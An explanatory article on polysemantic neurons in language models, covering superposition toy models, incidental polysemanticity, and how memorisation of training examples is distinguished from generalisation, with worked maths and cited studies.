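# Polysemantic neurons in language models: how to tell generalisation from memorisation when one neuron fires in many contexts

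## What a polysemantic neuron is, and why it might fire in many contexts

A polysemantic neuron is a single unit of a neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers have found such neurons in image classifiers, language models and brains. They make interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally, harder because no single label describes them. It is also hard to tell what a model has learned from the fact that one of its neurons fires in many contexts. If a neuron in a language model fires on recipes, court judgments and football reports, it may track something that all three share, which would help the model with text outside its training data. It may instead store fragments of particular training documents, or do neither. Counting the contexts is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

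### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares these numbers to longitude and latitude because they locate a word in an imaginary space where related words such as "cat" and "dog" lie close together. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on one token at a time.

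"Neuron" here means one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. In the simplest design, neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector $x$ and passes it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation, one number for each token. The neuron adds $a_i$ times a fixed output vector $v_i$ to the layer's output. So the input weights $w_i$ determine which inputs activate the neuron, and $v_i$ determines its effect when it is active. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two such sums together and can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. Some researchers describe the positive and negative ends, or poles, separately.

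A neuron "fires" when its activation is large, and the size of the activation matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated (removed) the weakest 92.2% of activations on every pass of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A list of contexts that includes every weak activation will therefore overstate the variety of contexts in which a neuron has an important effect.

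A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. With two neurons, a feature might lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so that at strength 5 it raises one activation by 4 and the other by 3. If each feature lay exactly along an axis, every neuron would carry one feature. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains why one might expect this alignment. In a purely linear network, any choice of axes would work equally well. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, which creates some pressure for features to line up with them, though often not enough to make them do so.

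According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, a single feature determines whether a monosemantic neuron activates strongly, while several features can do so for a polysemantic neuron. Polysemantic neurons are not directly related to polysemous words, which are words with several meanings, such as "bank". A neuron that fires on "bank" in both senses may only be detecting that string of letters, and a neuron can be polysemantic even if none of the words it responds to are ambiguous.

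### Where the term comes from

The idea of a polysemantic neuron predates the term. In the early 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, discussed schemes in which each concept was a pattern across many units and each unit took part in many concepts. Geoffrey Hinton wrote about the problem in 1981. Neuroscientists call the comparable behaviour of brain cells "mixed selectivity".

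Black and colleagues credit Nguyen and others (2016) and Olah and others (2017) as perhaps the first to explicitly identify polysemantic neurons in artificial image classifiers. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, described neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas" and showed one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), used the name "polysemantic neurons" for units that respond to multiple unrelated inputs. In a well-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

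Polysemantic neurons also occur in language models. Black and colleagues show one in GPT-2 Medium that fires strongly on commas in lists, adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and some prepositions.

### Generalisation, memorisation and overfitting

A model generalises when it performs well on unseen inputs by using structure shared across training examples. It memorises when it stores information specific to particular training examples, and at the extreme it reproduces them word for word. It overfits when it fits the training data in a way that makes its predictions on unseen data worse. A model can memorise without overfitting, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

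If a ten-digit phone number appears on two hundred copies of the same web page in the training data, a model may memorise it. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number about one in ten billion. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 99%, the model has memorised the number, and will produce all ten digits about nine times in ten when prompted with the words that come before it. Unseen pages do not contain the number, so predictions on them need not get worse, and the average error on unseen text can keep falling throughout training. The model would be overfitting if it began to put this number after every "call us on", because its predictions for other companies' pages would then get worse. A low error on unseen text is therefore no evidence that a particular neuron is free of memorised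 text.

### Five explanations for one neuron

The least troubling explanation is that the neuron responds to one broad property found in many settings, and observers noticed the settings before the property. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, applied this explanation to the cat-and-car neuron that he and his co-authors had made famous. He thinks cats and cars share a V shape, present in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. For years the accepted view had been that they shared no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool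 table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

Alternatively, the neuron may carry several unrelated features in superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal, so one neuron helps represent several features. Black and colleagues give an invented example in which neuron A responds to a cat's ear, a car wheel and a clock face, and neuron B responds to a dog's nose, a dumbbell and a car wheel. When both fire, they can activate a later neuron for cars, because the wheel is the only thing both respond to, while the signals for everything else stay below threshold. Superposition also causes interference, the unwanted signal that one feature adds to the reading of another.

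A neuron can also fire on very different passages because they share a word form. A neuron that detects "bank" will fire on both fishing stories and mortgage advice. The shared form can be hard to spot. In a passage from the essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses containing Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. He eventually concluded that the mixture was arbitrary, but then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

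A neuron might also fire in many contexts because it helps the model to store passages of training text. If it helps the model to recite a software licence, a line of verse and the phone number above, the contexts in which it fires are the passages it helps to store, and these may have nothing general in common.

The remaining explanation is an accident of training. Training starts from random weights, and a neuron may keep a response it started with by chance, or take on two features even though the layer had room to give each its own neuron. Poor network design can have a similar effect. Cammarata reports that when he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1's last layer, almost none of its neurons were easily interpretable. He says that 99–100% of them are with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change to model size or training data. If so, a shortage of neurons did not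 make that layer hard to interpret. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how "interpretable" is defined.

The five explanations lead to different expectations about what an investigator would see.

| Explanation | New text | Synonyms and paraphrases | Removal of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad concept | Fires wherever the concept occurs, including in settings nobody had listed | Keeps firing when the wording changes and the meaning stays | Predictions get worse on passages about the concept, whether or not the training data contained them |
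| Unrelated features in superposition | Fires on new instances of each feature | Keeps firing within each feature; no paraphrase leads from one feature to another | Several unrelated kinds of prediction get worse, perhaps only slightly, because other neurons help to carry each feature |
| Shared word form | Fires wherever the form occurs, in any sense | Stops when a synonym replaces the word | Predictions that depend on the form get worse, such as the completion of a half-written word |
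| Stored training text | Fires on copies and near copies of the stored passages, and rarely on fresh text about the same subjects | Weakens as the rewording departs from the original | Recitation of those passages fails; predictions on other text hardly change |
| Accident of training | Fires, but no description predicts where | No consistent effect | Little or no change |

These are tendencies, and the column on removal needs the most care. A small loss does not show that a response was an accident, since other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the missing one. If two useful features share a neuron by chance, all three predictions are the same as for superposition. Telling the two cases apart would require changing the training, because a pairing forced by lack of room should tend to persist in a better-trained network of the same size, while an accidental one should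 tend to disappear.

A neuron can also fit more than one row. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this branching "recursive generalisation". The neuron first detected a word form and later a meaning, so a test with synonyms could succeed or fail depending on which branch the investigator tried.

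A neuron of the kind in the top row responds to a single feature, so it is not polysemantic under the usual definition, even if many words activate it. For example, a neuron might fire on "physician", "stethoscope", "surgery hours" and the German "Arzt" because the model represents them all as related to medical practice. Using one internal representation for different wordings with a shared meaning is semantic compression, and it is close to what people hope to find when they look for generalisation inside a model. A reader who sees only the list of words could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

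### What is stored, and how

The table lists superposition and stored text as competing explanations because an investigator trying to explain one neuron will usually be guessing between them. Strictly, though, whether the model has stored a general feature or a particular example is a separate question from whether what it stored has a neuron to itself or shares neurons in superposition. Both general features and particular examples can be stored either way.

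A neuron might respond only to French text, in which case a general feature has its own neuron. The invented neurons for ears, wheels and clocks share general features between them. A neuron might also fire only on one software licence, and its neat label would then describe a piece of memorised text. The least intuitive combination is memorised examples in superposition, and *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* gives a clear example. The task is to recognise valid pairs of first name and last name. No rule leads from a first name to the right surname, so a network can succeed only by storing the list. The researchers built a small network by hand that does this in superposition, then ran experiments to see whether a trained network used the same mechanism. A direction in activation space that represents a single training example is called a data-point feature.

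It follows that "polysemantic" is no verdict on whether a neuron generalises, and "monosemantic" is not one either.

### Unrelated by whose standard?

The definition is imprecise because it depends on what counts as "unrelated". Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on how one defines a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear once someone understands the computation they support. They therefore describe a neuron by its function, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Cammarata goes further, writing in another passage that thezvi quotes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer more than about the neuron, because it means that nobody has a good explanation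 yet.

For example, a network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$, with some neurons working on the sum and others on the difference. A sum neuron fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large, so an observer who thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$ may call it a mixture, even though the sum is the natural quantity for this computation. Superposition is not needed to explain why the neuron looks mixed, because there are only two quantities to represent.

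But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see one meaning where there are several, because almost any set of contexts fits under a vague enough phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language-model agents to describe neurons, argues that earlier methods produce vague generalisations because they force a single description onto each neuron. It instead splits the examples that activate a neuron most strongly into distinct modes and describes each one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a related objection to Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK, he finds its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

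The number of neurons that appear to have one meaning depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model did not change between the two counts, so the difference must come from the tools, the sample and the standard of judgement. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

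A proposed concept can still be proved wrong by inputs that weren't used to come up with it. "Cat or car" covers the two original cases but gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. If the concept is "V shape", the neuron should respond to a pool table but not to a snail's shell. Hindustan Times reports that it doesn't respond to the shell. For some neurons, no single concept will pass such tests. Tigges and colleagues find one dominant role in most of the neurons they studied, but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic. They describe one that responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornado. Both words end in "ado", so it would be worth ruling out a shared word form before calling even that pair unrelated.

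## How superposition lets few neurons carry many features

Putting several unrelated features on one neuron makes them easy to confuse, so there must be some reason training produces such neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the best-known explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks small enough to understand completely, using artificial data whose features they chose. Each network had to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then rebuild the original.

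### The toy model

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each giving the strength of one feature. For example, $x_1$ might stand for "this text is in French" and $x_2$ for "this clause is about music". On each input, a feature is absent ($x_i = 0$) with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, representing how much it would help a real network with its task.

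The network first compresses the input into a hidden vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$:

$$h = Wx$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one column, $W_i$, for each feature. That column is the feature's direction, and $h$ is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The network then uses the same weights to read every feature back:

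$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias $b$ adds an adjustable constant to each reading. For a single feature $i$, the reading before the ReLU is

$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the directions of features $i$ and $j$ are at right angles, their overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ is zero and neither affects the other's reading. Otherwise feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$ in proportion to the overlap. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

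$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

which makes errors on important features more expensive.

### Why rare features can share a dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and a single hidden number. The network could keep one feature and drop the other, or it could give them opposite weights, $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only feature 1 is present, $h$ is positive, so feature 1 is read correctly and the ReLU turns the negative reading for feature 2 into zero. The same happens in reverse when only feature 2 is present. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel. At equal strengths $h$ is zero, and the output is the same as if neither feature were present.

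*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, calculates the error for two features that are each 0 or 1 and present independently with probability $p$. Dropping one feature gives an average squared error of $p$. If the features share a neuron, there are two errors whenever both are present, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. When each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. When each is present half the time, the error is 0.5 either way.

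The ReLU is essential to this. The best linear readout from the shared number explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Adding the ReLU raises that to about 99% when each feature is present 1% of the time. This is why Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version of their network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

For larger networks, they split the expected loss according to how many features are present at once:

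$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1} L_1 + S^n L_0$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on inputs with $k$ features present. When features are very sparse, $L_1$ and $L_0$ dominate. With only one feature present, all the interference falls on features that should read zero. The ReLU removes negative interference without adding to the loss, and a slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference too. When features are dense, most inputs contain several of them, so the features present interfere with one another, and the ReLU cannot correct those readings.

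### Five features in two dimensions

With two hidden numbers, each feature's direction is an arrow on a flat page. Five arrows of length 1, spaced evenly, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours (72° apart) and −0.81 for the others (144° apart). If feature 1 is present at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the remaining two have readings of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Only feature 1 still has a positive reading, which is now 0.69.

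The reading is too low because the bias reduces the signal as well as the interference. The network can compensate by making the arrows longer, and the arrows in Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons were longer. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a feature at full strength reads as 1. But any feature with a strength below about 0.31 reads as zero, so the network misses weak features.

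Collisions, where two or more features are present at once, can be harmless or very misleading. The table shows what happens when the arrows have length 1, the bias is −0.31, and every feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
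| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network's output leaves out both features that are present and includes feature 2, which is absent. Arrows 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2. The hidden vector is therefore the same as if feature 2 were present alone at strength 0.62, so a better readout would not help.

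How much this matters depends on how often features collide. If each of the five features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a collision is

$$1 - 0.99^5 - 5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.00098$$

or about one input in a thousand. If each is present half the time, the probability is $1 - \frac{1}{32} - \frac{5}{32} = \frac{26}{32}$, or about 81%. The pentagon that works almost perfectly for rare features would be useless for common ones.

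In a bigger layer, rarity alone does not prevent interference. With 400 features, each present in 1% of inputs, about 91% of inputs contain two or more. But features interfere only if their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often arranged features in small groups, with each group at right angles to the others, so that each feature interfered with only a few others. In a group of two features that point in opposite directions, both are present in only one input in ten thousand.

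### What changes with sparsity and importance

Elhage and colleagues first trained the five-feature network on features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions and still dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions changed similarly. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only as sparsity increased further.

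"Toy Models of Superposition" returns to the case of two features and one dimension to find where the changes happen. The experiment varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the probability of each feature being present from 100% down to 1%. Ten networks were trained at each setting. Depending on the setting, the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension or took it over, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. So whether a feature has a dimension to itself can depend as much on the features competing with it as on the feature itself.

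The arrangement also depends on how common each feature is. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the pentagon distorted. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, which left out the rare feature.

In these experiments, which features shared space also depended on whether they occurred together. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where they could not interfere with each other. Features that always occurred together tended to take directions at right angles if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. If language models behave similarly, a neuron that carries several features for lack of room may often carry ones that rarely appear in the same passage. Those features would look unrelated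 to anyone reading a list of the contexts where the neuron fires.

### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

The hidden numbers in this model are not quite neurons in the sense used here, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so rotating all the directions together could leave the output unchanged. The activation function in a feed-forward block rules this out and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

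That pressure cannot prevent features from sharing neurons when there are more features than neurons. A layer represents a feature only if the feature activates at least one neuron. If no neuron carried more than one feature, 100 neurons could carry at most 100 features, so a 100-neuron layer that represents 101 features must have at least one neuron that carries two or more. This holds however the feature directions are arranged and however later layers read them. Not every neuron has to be polysemantic, though. Elhage and colleagues found that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in toy models.

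A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover each feature exactly, with no interference. There is no superposition because the network is not representing more features than it has dimensions. Rotating the axes by 45° would put one feature on each axis.

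### Sharing a neuron by accident

Two features can also share a neuron when other neurons are unused. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows how random initialisation can produce it. The paper's model resembles the one above, but it has at least as many neurons as features and adds a penalty that favours using few neurons for each feature.

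Before training, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Leaving interference aside, the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

up to a constant factor. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty $\lambda$ reduces every weight by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink. As the feature becomes better represented, $\|W_i\|^2$ approaches 1 and a weight has to be larger to keep growing. Eventually only one is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

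With $m$ neurons, the chance that two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron is $1/m$. Half the time the two weights have the same sign, in which case the features interfere and one of them loses its place there. The other half of the time they have opposite signs, so each feature gives the other a negative reading and the ReLU removes it. The pair costs nothing, and training has no reason to separate it. For $n$ features, the expected number of shared pairs is

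$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 pairs with 256 neurons and still gives about four with 4,096 neurons, sixteen times the number of features. Experiments across this range matched the formula fairly well.

The result depends on something favouring the concentration of a feature on one neuron. Here it was the penalty, though Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons as a possible cause. The two features must also rarely occur together, and in this model they never did, because each training input contained only one feature. If they often occurred together, they would cancel and the loss would rise, so training would tend to move one of them off the shared neuron. In language, many unrelated features probably occur together rarely enough for the mechanism to be plausible, but that doesn't show how many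 of a language model's polysemantic neurons arose this way.

If two features still share a neuron after the model is retrained from a different random start, the pairing is probably not an accident. But it doesn't necessarily reflect a general concept, because patterns in the data also influence which features share a neuron when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

### What the theory assumes, and what later work has changed

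The toy model of Elhage and colleagues learns from an unlimited supply of fresh random inputs, so it has no repeated examples to memorise. The same kind of network can store the examples themselves when it learns from a small, fixed set. The toy model's features are also known in advance, whereas anyone studying a language model has to work out what its features are. Finally, the toy model assumes that each feature is a single direction. Work reviewed by Shi and colleagues suggests that this is too simple for some concepts. For example, language models appear to represent days of the week as points around a circle.

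Later theory supports the main claim about sparsity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) studies a related model in which the best way to divide dimensions among features can be calculated exactly. According to Shi and colleagues' account, features share dimensions only when their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much a feature varies through rare, large values. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, a kurtosis above 3 means being nonzero less than a third of the time. Even then, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The most important get one each and the least important get none, much as in the earlier experiments.

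Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and others on how wide a layer must be for one linear readout to recover every feature approximately, whichever $k$ of them are present. The required width grows roughly with $k^2$, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer can therefore represent a very large number of features if only a few are present at once. This result applies to the best possible arrangement of features, which training may not find.

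Interference can help a network when its features tend to occur together. The original experiments mostly used independent features, for which interference is noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" made "Christmas" more likely, so some leakage from one to the other improved the reconstruction. The network placed related words near each other and arranged the months in a circle.

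This happened mainly when the hidden layer was very narrow or training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words with 200 hidden dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when they added the penalty. In a smaller test with 12 features, the network used the helpful kind of overlap when it had fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. Superposition can therefore bring together related features as well as unrelated ones. A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" might carry two features in superposition, even though an observer would readily give it one label.

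Feed-forward neurons also have to compute with features, which is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, so no superposition appeared. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, a network of the same size spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

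Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much of a trained language model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of dimensions, how much from rotated directions, and how much from accidents of training.

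## How the same mechanism stores memorised examples

Unlike the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a language model trains on a finite collection of text and may see some of it many times. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, therefore trained the same kind of network on small, fixed datasets. The network stored the training examples themselves, arranged in the same geometry that the toy model had used for features.

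Researchers had reason to expect models to store memorised passages in superposition. A model could recite a passage by using one neuron to detect it and trigger its continuation, but a separate neuron for every passage would take up too much of the network. Superposition needs fewer neurons because passages share them. It suits stored passages well because a model reads only one passage at a time, so the detectors for two different passages never need to be active together.

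### Training examples as features

The network had 10,000 equally important features, each absent with probability 0.999, so a typical example contained about ten. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every example to length 1 and mostly used two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. They varied $T$, the number of training examples.

When $T$ was small, the plotted feature directions looked disordered, but the training examples' hidden vectors, $h_i = Wx_i$, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Each corner is a data-point feature, because it represents a single training example.

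The simplest case is when no two examples share a feature. The network can represent each of an example's ten features as an arrow pointing towards that example's corner, with a length proportional to the feature's strength in that example. When the example comes in, the ten arrows add up to the corner, and the network recovers the ten features from it at the right strengths. The feature plot looks messy because a feature's position depends only on which example happened to contain it. The scheme doesn't work for a new example, which mixes features from different corners with features that were not in any training example.

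More examples mean more corners, and neighbouring corners overlap more. To keep them apart, the network needs longer hidden vectors and a more negative bias. For exact recall, the length $r$ of each hidden vector must satisfy

$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\right) \geq 1$$

which gives a length of about 1.2 for five examples and 6.8 for thirty. With unlimited numerical precision, a network with two hidden dimensions could store any number of examples in this way, as long as they had no features in common. In practice, training penalises large weights, and larger datasets contain examples that overlap.

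To track the change from one kind of storage to the other, Henighan and colleagues measured the dimensionality of each training example:

$$D_X(i) = \frac{\|h_i\|^4}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} (h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

The sum includes example $i$ itself. The result is roughly the share of a dimension that the example has to itself. For five examples at the corners of a regular pentagon, with hidden vectors of length 1, the overlaps are the same as for the pentagon of features: 1 (with itself), 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. Their squares add up to 2.5, so

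$$D_X = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4$$

This is two dimensions divided among five examples. In general, $T$ examples in a regular polygon have a dimensionality of $2/T$ each.

With a large dataset, the examples no longer had corners of their own. Instead, five of the 10,000 general features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. Those five features had a dimensionality noticeably below 0.4, probably because small overlaps with the other 9,995 features added up. But five memorised examples form the same shape, so an investigator who saw only the pentagon could not tell whether the network had stored examples or general features.

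### When general features take over

Between the two extremes, the arrangement was hard to interpret and the loss on unseen examples peaked. Adding data first made the network worse and then better, a pattern known as double descent. The peak was small in absolute terms, at a loss of about 1.01. A network that always output zeros would have a loss of 1, because every input has length 1, and representing five of the 10,000 features perfectly would reduce that by only about 0.0005. Henighan and colleagues also found the peak in networks with more than two dimensions. It grew when they trained for longer or weakened the penalty on large weights, and it disappeared when they made the penalty strong enough.

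Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and, in a comment published with the paper, reported the same three stages at different dataset sizes. His networks left the memorising stage at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and reached general features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test loss peaked at up to 5,000 examples. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, used 1,000 features, each ten times as common as before, and found the transition at datasets ten times smaller. He also found double descent in a feed-forward network with a ReLU on its hidden layer, and in one trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The transition therefore seems much more reliable than the exact dataset size at which it occurs.

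Jermyn then found that the position of the transition could be better predicted from how often each feature had appeared. Networks trained on data of very different sparsity all began to learn general features once each feature had occurred about ten times. If a feature appears in one example in a thousand, that takes about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two observed transitions. The rule held less well for networks with more hidden dimensions. Changing the penalty on large weights did not move the transition, so that penalty did not seem to be what eventually limits memorisation.

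Jermyn also tested what happens when a large dataset contains a few duplicates, which is closer to the situation of a language model. Suppose there are $N$ features, each present with probability $1-S$ and with a typical strength of $A$. Learning one general feature helps on the $T(1-S)$ examples that contain it, a total benefit of about $AT(1-S)$. Memorising one example helps with all of its roughly $N(1-S)$ features, each time the example appears. If it appears $R$ times, the benefit is about $RNA(1-S)$. Memorising the example is worth more when

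$$R > \frac{T}{N}$$

up to a constant factor, which Jermyn's experiments put at about 0.4 for larger values of $T/N$. With 10,000 features and 300,000 examples, the threshold would be about 12 copies. At low values of $T/N$, memorisation took more copies than the rule predicts.

In one run with 30,000 examples, a single example appeared five times. The network represented it at one corner of the pentagon and four general features at the others. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features. A network can therefore store general features and memorised examples in the same two dimensions. If a neuron in a language model did the same, it would be wrong to classify it as only "general" or only "memorised".

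Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, tried the idea on a slightly more realistic network that had 512 hidden units and recognised handwritten digits. Real examples activate general features even when the network has also memorised them, so he looked for the direction in which each example stood out most. For a given direction, he squared the distance the example's hidden vector extends along it and divided by the sum of these squares over all examples. The example's score was the highest value of this ratio in any direction.

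Most digits scored about the same. A few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strangely drawn. The network may plausibly have memorised them as special cases, though Olah called the evidence far from conclusive. An unusual digit could also stand out without being memorised.

### How much a language model can memorise

Language models have a comparable transition, at least when they are small. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits by asking how much a trained model helps to compress a particular text, compared with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the two models give text $x$ the probabilities $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the amount memorised is approximately

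$$\log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Encoding the ten-digit phone number discussed earlier takes 33.2 bits with a reference model that has never seen it. It takes only 0.1 bits with the model that assigns 99% probability to each correct digit, so that model has memorised about 33 bits.

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings, which contain no general patterns, so the models could only memorise them. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised average capacity only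 from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

With real text, memorisation again rose with the size of the dataset, then fell. Loss on unseen text peaked when the information in the dataset was about equal to the model's capacity, and dropped quickly after that. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store passages individually has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. In Jermyn's account, repeated exposure to each feature matters more than running out of capacity. The two explanations have not been compared in the same experiment, and both could contribute.

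Large language models are far past this point on average. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, so the text would be nearly 200 times too large even after tenfold compression. But Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, so their result doesn't rule out that such a model memorises some text. A phone number that appears on 200 copies of a page is the kind of exception that Jermyn's repeated examples represent.

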